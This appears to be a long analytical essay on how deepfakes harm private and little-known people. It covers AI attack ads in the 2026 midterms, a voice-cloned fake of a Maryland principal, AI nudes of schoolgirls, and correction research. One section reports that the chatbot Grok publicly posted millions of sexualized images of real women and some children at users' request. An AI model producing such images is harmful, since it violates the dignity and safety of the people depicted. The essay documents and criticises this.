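The evidence suggests that spending on AI ads goes more to close, well-funded races than to obscure targets. In the two weeks to 25 October, advertisers spent more on the Senate races in Texas and Michigan than on any others except Ohio's, and Talarico and El-Sayed were both prominent targets. By contrast, outside groups spent an average of about $7.8 million per race over the whole campaign across 474 House and Senate races, according to federal filings totaled in Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026).

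The match between AI ads and the most expensive Senate races is imperfect. Solender's examples include none from Ohio, the most expensive of those races, and two from races for governor. The methods researchers and reporters use to find AI ads also favour expensive races, as does the undercount. But campaign money goes mainly to close races, and a consultant who replaces stock footage or an actor with AI will usually do so within a budget already assigned to a close race.

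Small races are cheap to saturate, so the cost of reaching viewers does not explain why attackers neglect obscure targets. By October, the average AI ad in Wesleyan's count had about $620,000 behind it, enough for about 15 million viewings at an assumed price of $40 per thousand. At the same price, an attacker could show a fake to the 10,000 viewers in the earlier invented example for $400. Small races attract little money because few people outside them care who wins.

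The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We looked at 78 election deepfakes* examined all 78 uses of AI that the magazine WIRED recorded in elections around the world in 2024. Half involved no intent to deceive. The researchers judged that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. They also argued that the main obstacle to spreading misinformation is distribution, which AI does not make cheaper.

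As in the 2024 cases, many of the 2026 ads hardly try to pass as genuine. In one from Stacy Garrity, Shapiro's opponent, the fake Shapiro says that AI made the ad, "thanks to big, beautiful data centers", and then brags about a $5 million contribution. One of Blakeman's ads shows on-screen text about having asked AI for a truthful ad, followed by scenes of Hochul at an upscale dinner and outside a police precinct, where a man offers her crack.

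But nobody has sorted the 220 ads by intent. WIRED's list included uses by candidates and journalists on their own behalf, while Wesleyan's collection records paid advertising. The 2026 advertisers paid for distribution, but a forger may not need to if the audience is small and its members all know one another.

An ad that is openly a joke can still make a harmful claim. Front Line Action's ad about El-Sayed carried written and spoken notices that AI had helped create it. It showed him in an invented family photo with the podcaster Hasan Piker and four women in niqabs, and playing a board game with cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". The group told CNN that his own statements and documented reporting supported the ad. A viewer who knows the board game never happened may still believe the link to terrorism that the scene was meant to suggest.

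### What the law offers a target

By October 2026, according to Solender, four states banned certain uses of deepfakes in political ads and 27 more required some form of disclosure. No federal law dealt specifically with AI-made political ads, so the help a target could get depended heavily on where they lived.

In September, Goodwin, a Democratic state representative running for lieutenant governor of Texas, filed a criminal complaint over AI ads run by the campaign of the incumbent, Dan Patrick. The ads showed her at a football game in a shirt that read "taxes" instead of "Texas". Texas bans such ads within 30 days of an election if they are meant to influence the result. Goodwin argued that the 30 days should be counted back from the start of early voting, which would start the ban about two weeks earlier.

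Patrick's campaign later removed the ads, which a spokesperson called "obvious parody". Removal is what many targets want most, but Goodwin got it only after the ads had run. The wording of the law also helps a well-organized attacker, who can publish a fake 31 days before an election and leave other people to circulate it.

Bichler had weaker legal grounds, because North Carolina has no law against using AI in campaign ads. In August she sent a legal letter to Michael Lee, the state senator she was challenging, about his AI ads. A letter like hers can still attract press coverage, but it cannot get a clip taken down if the attacker ignores it, as Van Orden did when he answered Cooke's letter with the duck.

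Free speech protections and federal law limit how far states can restrict election deepfakes. In August 2025 a federal judge, John Mendez, struck down two California laws after a challenge by Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody campaign ad with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris. Mendez held that the law letting people sue over deceptive election deepfakes violated the right to free speech. He found that the other law, which required large platforms to block such deepfakes, conflicted with the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

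Peter Loge, who directs a project on political ethics at George Washington University, told van Wagtendonk that such rules would be hard to write because lawmakers would have to decide how much AI is too much. He saw the problem as an incumbent "making stuff up" about his challenger, regardless of the tool.

Laws that require labels are easier to defend in court, but the labels may do little good. Scott Brennen, who studies technology policy at New York University, told Jackson (2026) that voters typically do not notice disclaimers in ads. In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, a warning shown before the clip partly worked, but the notices in campaign ads are often small and brief.

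Labels also became rarer as AI ads multiplied. Nearly half of the ads in Wesleyan's count had a label in May, but only 27 percent did by October. In September, unlabelled ads made up 69 percent of the ads and 78 percent of the spending, so they had more money behind them on average than labelled ads.

### What voters thought of the practice

Greenwood reports a 2026 survey for the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants in which 95 percent of likely voters said it was unacceptable for a campaign to use AI to make a video of an opponent saying something the opponent never said. Eighty-four percent objected even to a campaign generating a voice that sounds like its own candidate. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) cites a March Marist survey in which 85 percent of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation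 about the midterms.

None of this measures how a fake changes opinion of its target. People may be influenced by a technique they object to, and viewers who do not realize a clip is fake have no reason to object. *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere* (Brumfiel, September 2026) described the ads' effect on turnout as unclear, and no published experiment seems to have shown the 2026 fakes to some voters and withheld them from others. Companies such as Swayable already run tests of that kind on ordinary ads, so the campaigns may know more than they have published.

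Researchers have generally expected AI-made attack ads to have small effects, except possibly in races that voters hear little about. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* argues that an AI-made message has little influence in a campaign full of messages, but that AI content could have more where few messages circulate. It adds that even there, nobody has explained why AI content should work better than any other kind. In a school board race, for example, a leaflet that voters believed could have much the same effect.

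Ridout worries that candidates may spend more time fighting misinformation and less time presenting their own plans, an effect that polls of voters would not measure. A Senate campaign can have its press staff respond to a fake, but in a smaller race the candidate often has to do it, which leaves less time to knock on doors.

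## A school principal in Maryland, 2024

Eric Eiswert was the principal of Pikesville High School, in a Baltimore suburb with large Black and Jewish populations, when a fake of him spread across the internet in January 2024. He had worked in the county's schools for 27 years, was little known outside them, and had no press staff or advertising budget.

The fake was an audio clip that sounded like a secret recording. In it, a man who sounds like Eiswert complains about "ungrateful Black kids" who do badly on tests, says that certain staff members should never have got their jobs, and threatens to "join the other side" if one more Jewish resident complains to him.

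Police linked the clip to Dazhon Darien, the school's athletic director. Eiswert had been investigating a $1,916 payment that Darien had authorized to his own roommate, supposedly for coaching girls' soccer, and had talked to Darien about not renewing his contract. A prosecutor later told the court that Darien had bought a subscription to a voice-cloning website and uploaded audio of a private conversation the two men had in the principal's office in 2023 (Segelbaum and Griffin, 2025, *‘Life will never be the same’*).

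When researchers faked the Dutch politician Buma in 2019, they needed a famous target with hours of public recordings, but Darien needed only a recorded conversation with his boss. People with little footage online can still be faked by a colleague who records them.

### Why people believed the clip

On the evening of 16 January, three teachers, including Darien, received an email with the clip attached, according to The Banner, a Baltimore news organization that read the charging documents. Another of the teachers told police that she forwarded it to a student "who she knew would rapidly spread the message". She also sent it to the media and to the NAACP, the civil rights organization. By the next day the clip had spread widely on social media, partly through an Instagram account about Baltimore crime with hundreds of thousands of followers.

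The BBC's *The racist AI deepfake that fooled and divided a community* reports that within hours one version of the clip was well on its way to two million views, about 60 times the population of Pikesville. The unknown target in the earlier invented example had 10,000 viewers. Eiswert had an audience as large as a celebrity's because the accusation was about racism in schools, which interests millions of people who would otherwise have had no interest in him. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert who analysed the clip for police, told Michigan Public in *A Baltimore-area teacher is accused of using AI* (2024) that the target was "just some guy trying to get through his day".

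The clip was audio only, so listeners could not look for odd mouth movements. It used school jargon and named real staff. Its flaws included audible cuts between sentences and a rather flat voice, but few people sharing it were listening for them.

Alfie Malone, a Black part-time postman and podcaster in Baltimore, tried to check. He found genuine recordings of Eiswert on social media, thought they sounded like the clip, and shared it. Genuine photographs had helped Kramer's viewers spot synthetic ones, but the comparison misled Malone because Darien had cloned the voice from Eiswert's own speech.

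Malone told the BBC that people believed the clip mainly because it felt true. It reminded him of slurs and discrimination he had faced at school and at work. He knew almost nothing about Eiswert, so he judged the clip by how some people in authority had treated him. A fake of an unknown principal only had to match what listeners expected of principals, whereas a fake of Nancy Pelosi had to match her record.

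Eiswert's former colleagues defended his character, while many current and former students thought he had made the remarks. DeRay McKesson, an activist with nearly a million followers, demanded that the district fire him, then conceded after the arrest that he had been fooled, according to the Taipei Times (2024). In a post quoted by HotAir (2024), a conservative blog, McKesson wrote that Eiswert had been his social studies teacher and that he was "in no way surprised". Knowing the target helps only if people came away with a good opinion of him, and a pupil may see a teacher quite differently than a colleague does.

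Staff at the school also thought the clip was a real recording, so they feared that someone might have hidden microphones in the building. One person started taking sensitive phone calls in a car.

### Ninety-nine days

Eiswert told detectives on the first day that he had not said those things, that he believed someone had used AI, and that he suspected Darien, and he was right on all three points.

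| Date | Time since 17 January 2024 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 17 January 2024 | 0 days | The clip goes viral, police open an inquiry and Eiswert tells them it is fake |
| About 19 January | 2 days | Eiswert's union, by its own account, gives the school district a forensic analysis showing that the clip is fake |
| March | about 8 weeks | Two outside experts tell The Banner that the evidence of AI is overwhelming |
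| 25 April | 99 days | Police announce that the recording is not authentic and arrest Darien |
| 28 April 2025 | 467 days | A judge sentences Darien |

The police took 99 days to refute the clip in public, even with outside help. Baltimore County Police's *Athletic Director Charged in Pikesville High School AI Case* (2024) describes two outside analyses. Catalin Grigoras of the University of Colorado Denver found traces of AI and concluded that a person had then edited the audio and added background noise. Farid found that someone had spliced several recordings together. Sood, an executive at the voice-security company Pindrop, published an analysis that also found the clip doctored but concluded that AI had not generated it. The best evidence came from Darien's phone, which investigators needed nine months to unlock and which showed that he had searched for "AI Voice Cloning".

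During those 99 days the district kept Eiswert on paid leave. So many angry parents and students called the school's front desk that families trying to make ordinary arrangements had trouble getting through. One of the threats he received said the world would be better if he were underground. Police patrolled his home, according to the Associated Press report in Newsday. He later alleged in a lawsuit that the district locked him out of his email, cut him off from colleagues, and removed him even though he had passed a polygraph test (Law&Crime's *'Refused to correct the record'* describes the complaint).

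The principal had the access to the press that Powell thought private people like Elmer Gertz lacked. His union denied within days that the recording was real, and Kristen Griffith, an education reporter, published the denial. Many of her readers treated it as an excuse and became angrier.

Those readers were being reasonable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 of every 100 leaked recordings of bosses in early 2024 were fake. Everyone falsely accused denies the recording, and so does a tenth of those who said the words. That gives 2 truthful denials and about 10 false ones, so a reader who knows only that the boss denies it should put the chance of innocence at about 17 percent. If a forensic test that catches 95 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine recordings then flags this one, the chance rises to about 80 percent.

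The analysis the union says it gave the district might have changed many minds, although readers would have discounted a report from Eiswert's own side. His lawyers complained that for months the superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said only that she could not confirm the recording was genuine, according to WMAR's *Former Pikesville principal sues Baltimore County school system*. The Banner reported at the time that her first message to the school community called the statements "deeply disturbing". A parent who read that would reasonably have assumed the district thought Eiswert had made them.

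### How much he recovered

The eventual refutation was about as authoritative as a private person could hope for. The police chief, the county executive, the state's attorney and the superintendent held a joint press conference. Rogers also wrote to staff and families that investigators had verified that Darien made the recording with AI. Her message is headed *April 24, 2024 Staff and Community Update*, though it describes the arrest made the next day.

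She did not explicitly say that Eiswert was innocent. She repeated that the statements in the recording did not reflect the school system's values, promised "all parties" a fresh start, and left temporary administrators in charge of Pikesville for the rest of the school year because of the incident's impact. Eiswert did not return to Pikesville and became principal of Sparrows Point Middle School, in the same district.

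Nobody surveyed Pikesville before or after the clip was refuted, so the only evidence of how far opinion recovered is anecdotal. When a BBC reporter visited in August 2024, Sharon, who lived near the school, talked for several minutes as if the clip were real. Her husband reminded her that it was fake. She agreed that she had found that out later, and said she was still angry about it. Malone had spoken the same day to a friend who had never heard that the clip was fake.

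Malone's friend hadn't heard the news, and a more widely publicized announcement might have reached him. Sharon had heard it but still felt much as she had before. Only her reaction is an example of continued influence, and it is harder to address.

At Darien's sentencing in April 2025, Judge Jan Marshall Alexander said that Eiswert had clearly not made the remarks, but that a good part of the community would always see him differently. Eiswert told the court that he was slowly rebuilding his career.

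Darien had faced charges of theft, stalking, disrupting school operations and retaliating against a witness. He entered an Alford plea only to disrupting school operations, which means he did not admit guilt but accepted that prosecutors could prove the case. He was sentenced to four months in jail, out of a maximum of six. While searching his devices, investigators had found evidence of unrelated crimes. In November 2026 a federal judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison for sexually exploiting eight boys, according to WCBM's *Former Baltimore County athletic director sentenced for child exploitation crimes* (2026).

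The short sentence for the fake reflected how poorly existing law fitted such cases. A bill to ban the use of AI to impersonate people failed in Maryland's legislature in 2025. The next year the state made certain uses of deepfakes a crime from October 2026, according to WCBM's *Former High School AD at center AI scandal pleads guilty* (2026). The law came too late for Eiswert, who had sued Darien, two teachers and the school system in January 2025. The parties settled on undisclosed terms, The Banner reported.

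The clip also damaged someone whose voice was not in it. At one point the speaker addresses a "Kathy", and people quickly decided that this was Kathryn Albert, the assistant principal. She sued Darien and the school system in June 2026. According to The Banner, her complaint says that parents and students accused her of racism, strangers threatened her online, and the top search results for her name referred to the clip. She moved to another school in June 2024, saw a therapist and put cameras around her house. No court has tested these allegations. Her position was awkward because, unlike Eiswert, she had no words of her own to deny and could only say that the conversation she had supposedly listened to never took place.

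### What a correction leaves behind

Sharon's anger after learning the truth resembles what psychologists find in studies using invented people. The political scientist Emily Thorson corrected a false charge against a candidate, then measured attitudes to him. She called the lingering dislike "belief echoes".

In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments with fake confessions, many participants accepted that the video was fake and still judged the person guilty. The security firm Red Sky Alliance's summary, *Exposed Deepfakes Can Still Cloud Judgement*, reports that the three experiments had 175, 275 and 223 participants, and that a second scenario showed a vegan influencer confessing to secretly eating meat. A general warning that deepfakes exist was less effective than a warning about the particular clip.

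Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, used a larger sample and a different kind of fake, which accuses someone who does not appear in it. In the first experiment, 1,250 people in the UK read about an invented hit-and-run that seriously injured a woman. The account included a remark by Christian Whittaker, an invented local politician, about the dangerous road. Then 1,004 of them watched a deepfake of a woman on a podcast saying she saw Whittaker drive away from the crash, and the other 246 saw no video. Half of the viewers first read a warning that the video "has been flagged as a deepfake" and that its content was therefore likely to be false.

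Viewers thought Whittaker guiltier than the control group did, even if they had read the warning. The warning did lower guilt scores, and the published test statistics imply a reduction of about 0.76 standard deviations.

Some viewers heard the witness speak with a British accent and others with an Indian one. British participants judged the Indian-accented version more reliable and less likely to be fake, although the team had expected them to trust it less. One possible reason is that people notice flaws in a cloned voice more easily when the accent is their own.

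In the second experiment, with 1,250 new participants, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. The warning lowered guilt ratings by about 0.73 standard deviations when she was introduced as a doctor and 0.27 when she was introduced as a fraudster, whom viewers already trusted less. Together, warning people and discrediting the witness removed only about half of the harm. Even in the condition that hurt Whittaker least, people rated him about one standard deviation guiltier than the control group did.

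Part of that suspicion may be sensible caution. The warning said that the content was "likely" to be false, so a viewer could reasonably still have some doubts about Whittaker, whereas the control group had never heard anyone accuse him. In the Maryland case, by contrast, Baltimore County police announced that they had conclusive evidence the recording was fake.

Spearing and colleagues favour another explanation, that a correction can leave a gap in people's understanding of an event. If Whittaker didn't drive the car, someone else did, but viewers have no other suspect, so they drift back to suspecting him. This would make Eiswert's reputation easier to repair than Whittaker's. Once people accept that the recording is fake, there is no rant left to explain, and the police identified a culprit with a motive.

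### Reasons for optimism about corrections

According to the same paper, corrections often remove the whole effect of false information on people's impressions of a person. Most of that research used several untrue descriptions of someone's behaviour, with few concrete details, instead of one vivid allegation. Eiswert's case falls somewhere between the two, because the clip depicted a specific incident but mainly damaged the general impression of him as a teacher.

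A local target also has an advantage over a film star, because the audience that decides whether he keeps his job is small and one organization can contact all of it. Rogers could write to every employee and family, and former colleagues who had worked with Eiswert for years were ready to vouch for him. His employer could also act on the evidence whatever the public thought, and it gave him another school to run.

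The clip had spread far beyond any school mailing list. Even if every resident of Pikesville had read Rogers's message, there would have been fewer than 2 readers for every 100 views of one version of the clip. National news of the arrest must have reached many of the other people who heard the clip, but most private people could not expect that coverage. This case received it because it was new, and prosecutors could find hardly any others like it in the country.

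The timing also differed, because participants in the experiments by Clark and Lewandowsky and by Spearing read the warning moments before the clip, while people in Pikesville had 99 days to form an opinion, repeat it to friends and act on it. A correction after that long could change what they believed about Eiswert, but it could not undo any threats they had already sent. Much of the harm he suffered did not depend on what people believed afterwards.

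### The Pennsylvania cheerleaders

In 2021, police in Pennsylvania made the opposite mistake when they accused a mother of making a deepfake of high school cheerleaders vaping to get them thrown off the squad. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, report that video forensic experts found no evidence that anyone had manipulated the footage. Asked how the police had decided it was fake, the arresting officer said he had relied on his "naked eye".

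Being unknown hurt the mother accused of forging a video of teenagers much as it hurt Eiswert. Strangers who read the accusation had no earlier opinion of her to weigh against it. To prove that she had not forged the video, she needed experts willing to study a clip of somebody else's children. A false accusation of fakery, which requires no technology, can therefore harm a little-known person as a fake can.

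Talk of deepfakes makes such accusations easier to believe. In the first of two experiments by Ternovski and colleagues, 1,396 Americans watched an actor play a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer before conventional medicine. Half saw the real footage and half saw a deepfake version, and half of each group first read a general warning about deepfakes. Among participants who saw the deepfake, 24 percent thought it was fake without the warning, compared with 35 percent with it. But the warning also made participants who saw the real footage more suspicious, and it did not improve participants' ability to tell the two apart.

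In the second experiment, 1,925 people who knew that Mitt Romney was a Republican watched a genuine clip from 2002 in which he promised to protect abortion rights. Those who had read the warning were more likely to think it was fake. People who know only a little about someone may be especially prone to this error, because to them a true but surprising clip looks just like an implausible forgery.

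The Pennsylvania case shows why it could have been risky for Baltimore County's police to move faster. They consulted two forensic analysts before they named a forger, whereas the Pennsylvania officer relied on his own eyes. But the school district could have cast doubt on the recording without accusing anyone of forging it. On the third day, in January 2024, it could have told parents that Eiswert denied the remarks, that an expert hired by his union had found the clip fake, and that they should not assume he was guilty.

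## Sexual fakes of schoolgirls and private women

Most deepfake videos put a woman's face into pornography. In 2019 Deeptrace, an Amsterdam security company, searched the web for deepfake videos and found 14,678, almost twice as many as seven months earlier. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019) reported that 96 percent were pornographic. Every subject of the pornographic videos was a woman, and 99 percent were actresses or musicians. A quarter were South Korean pop singers.

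The breakdown of who appeared, which suggests that private women had little to fear, covers only 7,144 videos from five dedicated sites, as Vice noted. Those sites sold advertising, so their owners had reason to prefer faces that visitors would recognize. The breakdown would have missed a fake that a man made of his ex-girlfriend and showed to his friends. Deeptrace also left still pictures out of its count, although its report describes an app, launched that June, that took 30 seconds to turn a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. The makers withdrew the app within days, after a journalist wrote about it, but copies kept circulating.

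### From 250 photographs to one

In 2019, most apps for making deepfake videos required around 250 images of the target, according to IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*. Few private people had that many online. By 2025, 20 photographs could be enough to adapt an image generator to one person, according to *Deepfakes on Demand* by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025). They counted almost 35,000 adapted generators that anyone could download. Of the 2,000 they examined closely, 96 percent depicted women. The people depicted included Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

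Newer tools need only one photograph, such as one from a school or company website. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) examined posts collected over 41 days in early 2026 from an anonymous message board where users upload a photograph and ask others to make a sexual fake from it. Of the 24,105 fakes identified, 55.8 percent showed people who were not celebrities. Among videos, the share was 60.3 percent. The study counted anyone with more than 10,000 followers on one platform as a celebrity, so the non-celebrities were little known even by the standards of social media.

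Software sorted the images, and its labels matched the researchers' on 88 of 100 test images. If it mislabeled celebrities and non-celebrities at the same rate, the true share of non-celebrities would be about 58 percent. The comparison with earlier studies is less reliable. In those studies, 4.7 percent of targets were non-celebrities, but one of the main sites examined allowed only fakes of celebrities, so some of the apparent increase comes from using different sources.

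Cui and colleagues argue that researchers overlooked private targets because each appears in only a few fakes, which rarely spread beyond the original thread. The women may never find out, and those who do may not want to come forward.

Most of the fakes show private people, but this doesn't mean that a private woman is more likely to be targeted than a famous one, because nearly everybody is private. The board's celebrity fakes showed 2,700 different people. Suppose, using invented populations, that there are 100,000 celebrities and 100 million private women whose pictures the board's users could find. Even if each of the roughly 13,400 private fakes showed a different woman, a private woman's chance of appearing would be about 1 in 7,400, compared with 1 in 37 for a celebrity. The ten most targeted celebrities averaged almost 170 fakes each in those six weeks.

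A forger who needs only one photograph can now target someone he knows. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh quotes a post that invited the platform's users to see "your neighbor or a girl you know" without clothes.

### Lancaster Country Day School

In 2023 and 2024, two 14-year-old boys at a private school in Pennsylvania used an AI app to make fake nudes of girls they knew. They took the source pictures from Instagram, TikTok, yearbooks, school photos and FaceTime calls (Scolforo, 2026, *Two private school boys get probation for using AI*). The Lancaster County District Attorney's Office identified 60 victims, all female and all but one under 18. Forty-eight were students at the school, and the other 12 were acquaintances who appeared in the photographs.

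The fakes had a very small known audience. The boys exchanged them in a private chat on Discord, a messaging service, where police later found 347 images and videos. They came to light in November 2023 because one boy sent a picture, apparently by mistake, to a chat room that included other students. One of those students deleted it and removed him from the room.

That month the school received an anonymous tip that a named student was rumored to have AI-altered nudes of other students. It did not tell the police or the state's child abuse hotline. It received more information in May 2024 and reported to the hotline on 4 June, but the criminal investigation began only when parents went to the police. The boys took photographs in both years, so they seem to have continued after the tip.

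The district attorney, Heather Adams, decided that the school had committed no crime, because Pennsylvania's reporting law exempted harm that one child does to another. She urged legislators to change the law. FOX43's *Parents of alleged victims in AI porn scandal* reported that parents sued the school over the tip. Students protested, and school leaders left.

In March 2026 each boy admitted to 59 felony counts of sexual abuse of children. The court ordered six months' probation, 60 hours of community service, no contact with the victims and $12,000 towards the victims' counseling, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *2 Teens in Lancaster Co. Juvenile Court Ordered to Serve Probation*. The judge said adults would probably have gone to state prison. If the boys stay out of trouble, they can have the case expunged after two years. The sentence came 28 months after the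 tip.

Cases like this one become known partly by luck, so surveys should be a better guide to how common they are. Hawkins and colleagues cite one survey in which 15 percent of American high school students had heard about a sexual deepfake of someone associated with their school, and another in which 13 percent of British teenagers had "experienced" a sexually explicit deepfake image.

Neither figure measures how many teenagers have been depicted in a fake. One victim can be enough for a whole school to hear about a fake. If every school had 1,000 students and one school in seven had a victim, close to 15 percent of students could have heard about a fake at their school, but only about 1 in 7,000 would be a victim. The word "experienced" could cover both a girl who found a fake of herself and a boy who saw one of a singer. Figures for adults have similar problems. *Deepfake Technology and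 Gender-Based Violence* (Lazard, Capdevila and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 64 articles and found it difficult to say how common the abuse is, partly because researchers often group AI fakes with other altered or stolen images.

### Grok and the women of X

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the platform's chatbot, to undress women and children in real photographs. Grok posted the results publicly. Interest surged on 31 December, when Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

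Over the next nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, 14 times as many as in the nine days before. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) conservatively estimates that 1.8 million of them were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 images from an 11-day period and classed 65 percent as sexualized, which implies about 3 million sexualized images of men, women and children. The sample included 101 sexualized images of children, which the group scaled up to 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

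The group counted swimwear and underwear as sexualized, and some people may have asked for such pictures of themselves, though later evidence suggests that few did. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) confirmed 1,526 conversations from February and March in which a user asked Grok for a sexualized image of a real person and got one. The user claimed to be the person pictured in only 57 of them.

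It is less certain how many of the women were famous. For *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) used software to look for public figures in 20,000 Grok images from the last week of December and found them in 6 percent. Bouchaud concluded that the great majority of the images probably showed ordinary users or minor influencers. But the sample included images of every kind, and the public figures who appeared most often were Donald Trump, Musk and four footballers, so many of the images of public figures may not have been sexual. The software also could not identify public figures it had not been trained to recognize.

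Fontana and colleagues looked only at sexualized images, and public figures made up a much larger share.

| Source | Images counted | Public figures | Private or unrecognized people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ajder and colleagues, 2019 | Pornographic videos on five sites | almost all | almost none |
| Cui and colleagues, early 2026 | Sexual fakes on one request board | 44% | 56% |
| Bouchaud, December 2025 | All kinds of Grok images | 6% | most of the rest |
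| Fontana and colleagues, February–March 2026 | Sexualized Grok images | 60% | 23%, plus 17% "other" |

The 60 percent includes content creators, who were the largest group at 25 percent and may have had quite small followings. The software that assigned these roles was right only 52 percent of the time when the researchers checked it, and people who tried the same task often disagreed about who was private. Fontana and colleagues consider their figure for private people conservative because some private people probably ended up in other categories, but some people may also have been wrongly counted as private. At most, the figures support the conclusion that both groups were common among the targets.

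X limited Grok's image generation to paying users on 8 January and about a week later said it would no longer allow requests for real people in revealing clothing. By 13–14 January, the share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to below 10 percent, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). Grok's own website and app could still make far more explicit images. In the weeks Fontana and colleagues studied, about 3 percent of public conversations in which Grok made an image still produced a sexualized picture of a real person. Nine users were responsible for a fifth of those cases.

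Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations. Indonesia and Malaysia announced they would block Grok, according to Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* (2026). The European Commission formally began investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Techdirt reported in July that police had arrested several people for using Grok to make sexual images of children, and that xAI, Musk's AI company, was suing a user and was itself being sued over such images.

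### Harm when nobody is fooled

Under the learning model, a fake that nobody believes does no harm, and the Grok episode is close to a pure test of this prediction. The request to undress a woman appeared in the same thread as the result, so few people who saw both could have mistaken the picture for a real photograph. The women still objected. One wrote "Immediately delete this" on 5 January, in a post quoted by Conger and colleagues, and complained that she had not given permission.

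The girls in Lancaster told the court about anxiety attacks, loss of trust and difficulty concentrating on schoolwork. Detectives had shown them pornographic pictures and asked them to identify their own faces. One victim said she "needed trauma therapy to even walk around my neighborhood". Another said that one of the boys had shown "fake empathy" while girls confided in him, before they learned that he had helped make the pictures.

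These pictures do harm even when nobody believes they are real. It is humiliating for a girl to know that boys in her class have made and looked at sexual pictures of her, even though the boys know the pictures are fake. She has also lost control over who sees her in a sexual way, and denying that the pictures are real can't restore that control, because the boys never claimed they were. Victims are afraid because they don't know who has copies. Victims told the Pennsylvania court that they never knew when the pictures might appear again.

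A recruiter who finds one of these pictures in ten years, separated from the thread where it was posted, may not remember the court case and might think the picture is real. Knowing nothing else about the woman, the recruiter might judge her by it, which would add to the harm she has already suffered.

Lazard and colleagues list reputational damage, trouble in relationships, anxiety and depression among the effects of sexual deepfakes, but say little research has examined what victims go through. Fontana and colleagues cite interviews with 75 people, which found isolation and a sense that the abuse threatened the person's whole existence. Those interviews covered image-based sexual abuse in general, which includes sharing genuine nude pictures, so they may not exactly describe the effects of fakes. Victims who speak to researchers or in court may also have suffered more than those who stay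 silent.

Famous women face a much greater volume of fakes. In 2019 the four biggest sites hosting them had drawn 134 million views, an average of at least 10,000 per video. Scarlett Johansson says people assume the fakes are not really her, but a fake can humiliate her even if people don't believe it. Lazard and colleagues call for research on whether people use such fakes to silence women in politics.

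Someone who makes a sexual fake of a famous woman is usually a stranger she will never meet. A schoolgirl may share a classroom with the person who made hers, and the few people who see it may be most of the people she knows. But a private woman who never learns of a fake is spared the fear and humiliation, while a famous woman can hardly avoid finding out. Nobody seems to have measured harm to both groups in the same way, so the evidence does not show which group suffers more.

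### Getting pictures taken down

In May 2025 President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. Since 19 May 2026 the law has also required platforms to remove such an image, and any duplicates, within 48 hours of a valid request. This rule applies broadly to websites and apps where users post material, and a platform that ignores it can face a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

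The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, enforces the removal rule. On the rule's first day, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that fail to act or offer no way to request removal. ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026) reported that the agency had already sent reminders to companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X, and Newsroom America noted warning letters to a dozen websites a day later. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explained what victims can do if a platform has not responded within 48 hours. By then, the agency does not seem to have announced any penalty or published how many requests platforms had met in time.

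The evidence is better for the law's first year, before the removal rule applied. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, followed three large forums from November 2024 to September 2025. In the spring of 2025 the House of Representatives passed the act, and within a week the best-known site for sexual deepfakes closed. The researchers estimated how much would have been posted without these events by combining trends in each forum's other pornographic sections to match the deepfake section before the spring. Posting of sexual fakes then rose above the estimate on all three forums, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro saw no sign that anyone was taking fakes down.

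Users of the closed site may have moved to other forums, which would raise activity there even if the law deterred some people. The study therefore cannot separate the law's effect from the closure's, and it does not cover the 48-hour rule. But the 24,105 fakes on the request board date from early 2026, when publishing them had been a federal crime for more than eight months, so the threat of prosecution did not stop people there.

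Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023, by contrast, requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk that users will come across illegal content, whether or not a victim has complained. Ofcom, the communications regulator, began enforcing those duties in March 2025 and has sent formal information notices to two of the three forums. The law covered all three, so the lack of visible removals up to September 2025 suggests that it, too, had little early effect.

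Other laws target the tools. In July 2026 xAI sued to block a Minnesota ban on technology that undresses people in pictures. Techdirt, though unsympathetic to such apps, called the law overbroad and probably unconstitutional. The European Union has also banned such apps, with enforcement due in December 2026, according to the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions (2026).

The American rule sets the same 48-hour removal deadline for famous and private women. Nobody seems to have timed removals for the two groups, but older evidence suggests that a formal right to complain does not guarantee equal treatment. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 audit of X in which researchers posted AI-generated nudes and then reported them. Reports of nonconsensual nudity led to no removals in three weeks, while copyright complaints got images removed quickly. Only the copyright owner can make such a complaint. A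 celebrity may have an agency or lawyer to pursue one, but the copyright in a school portrait often belongs to the photographer.

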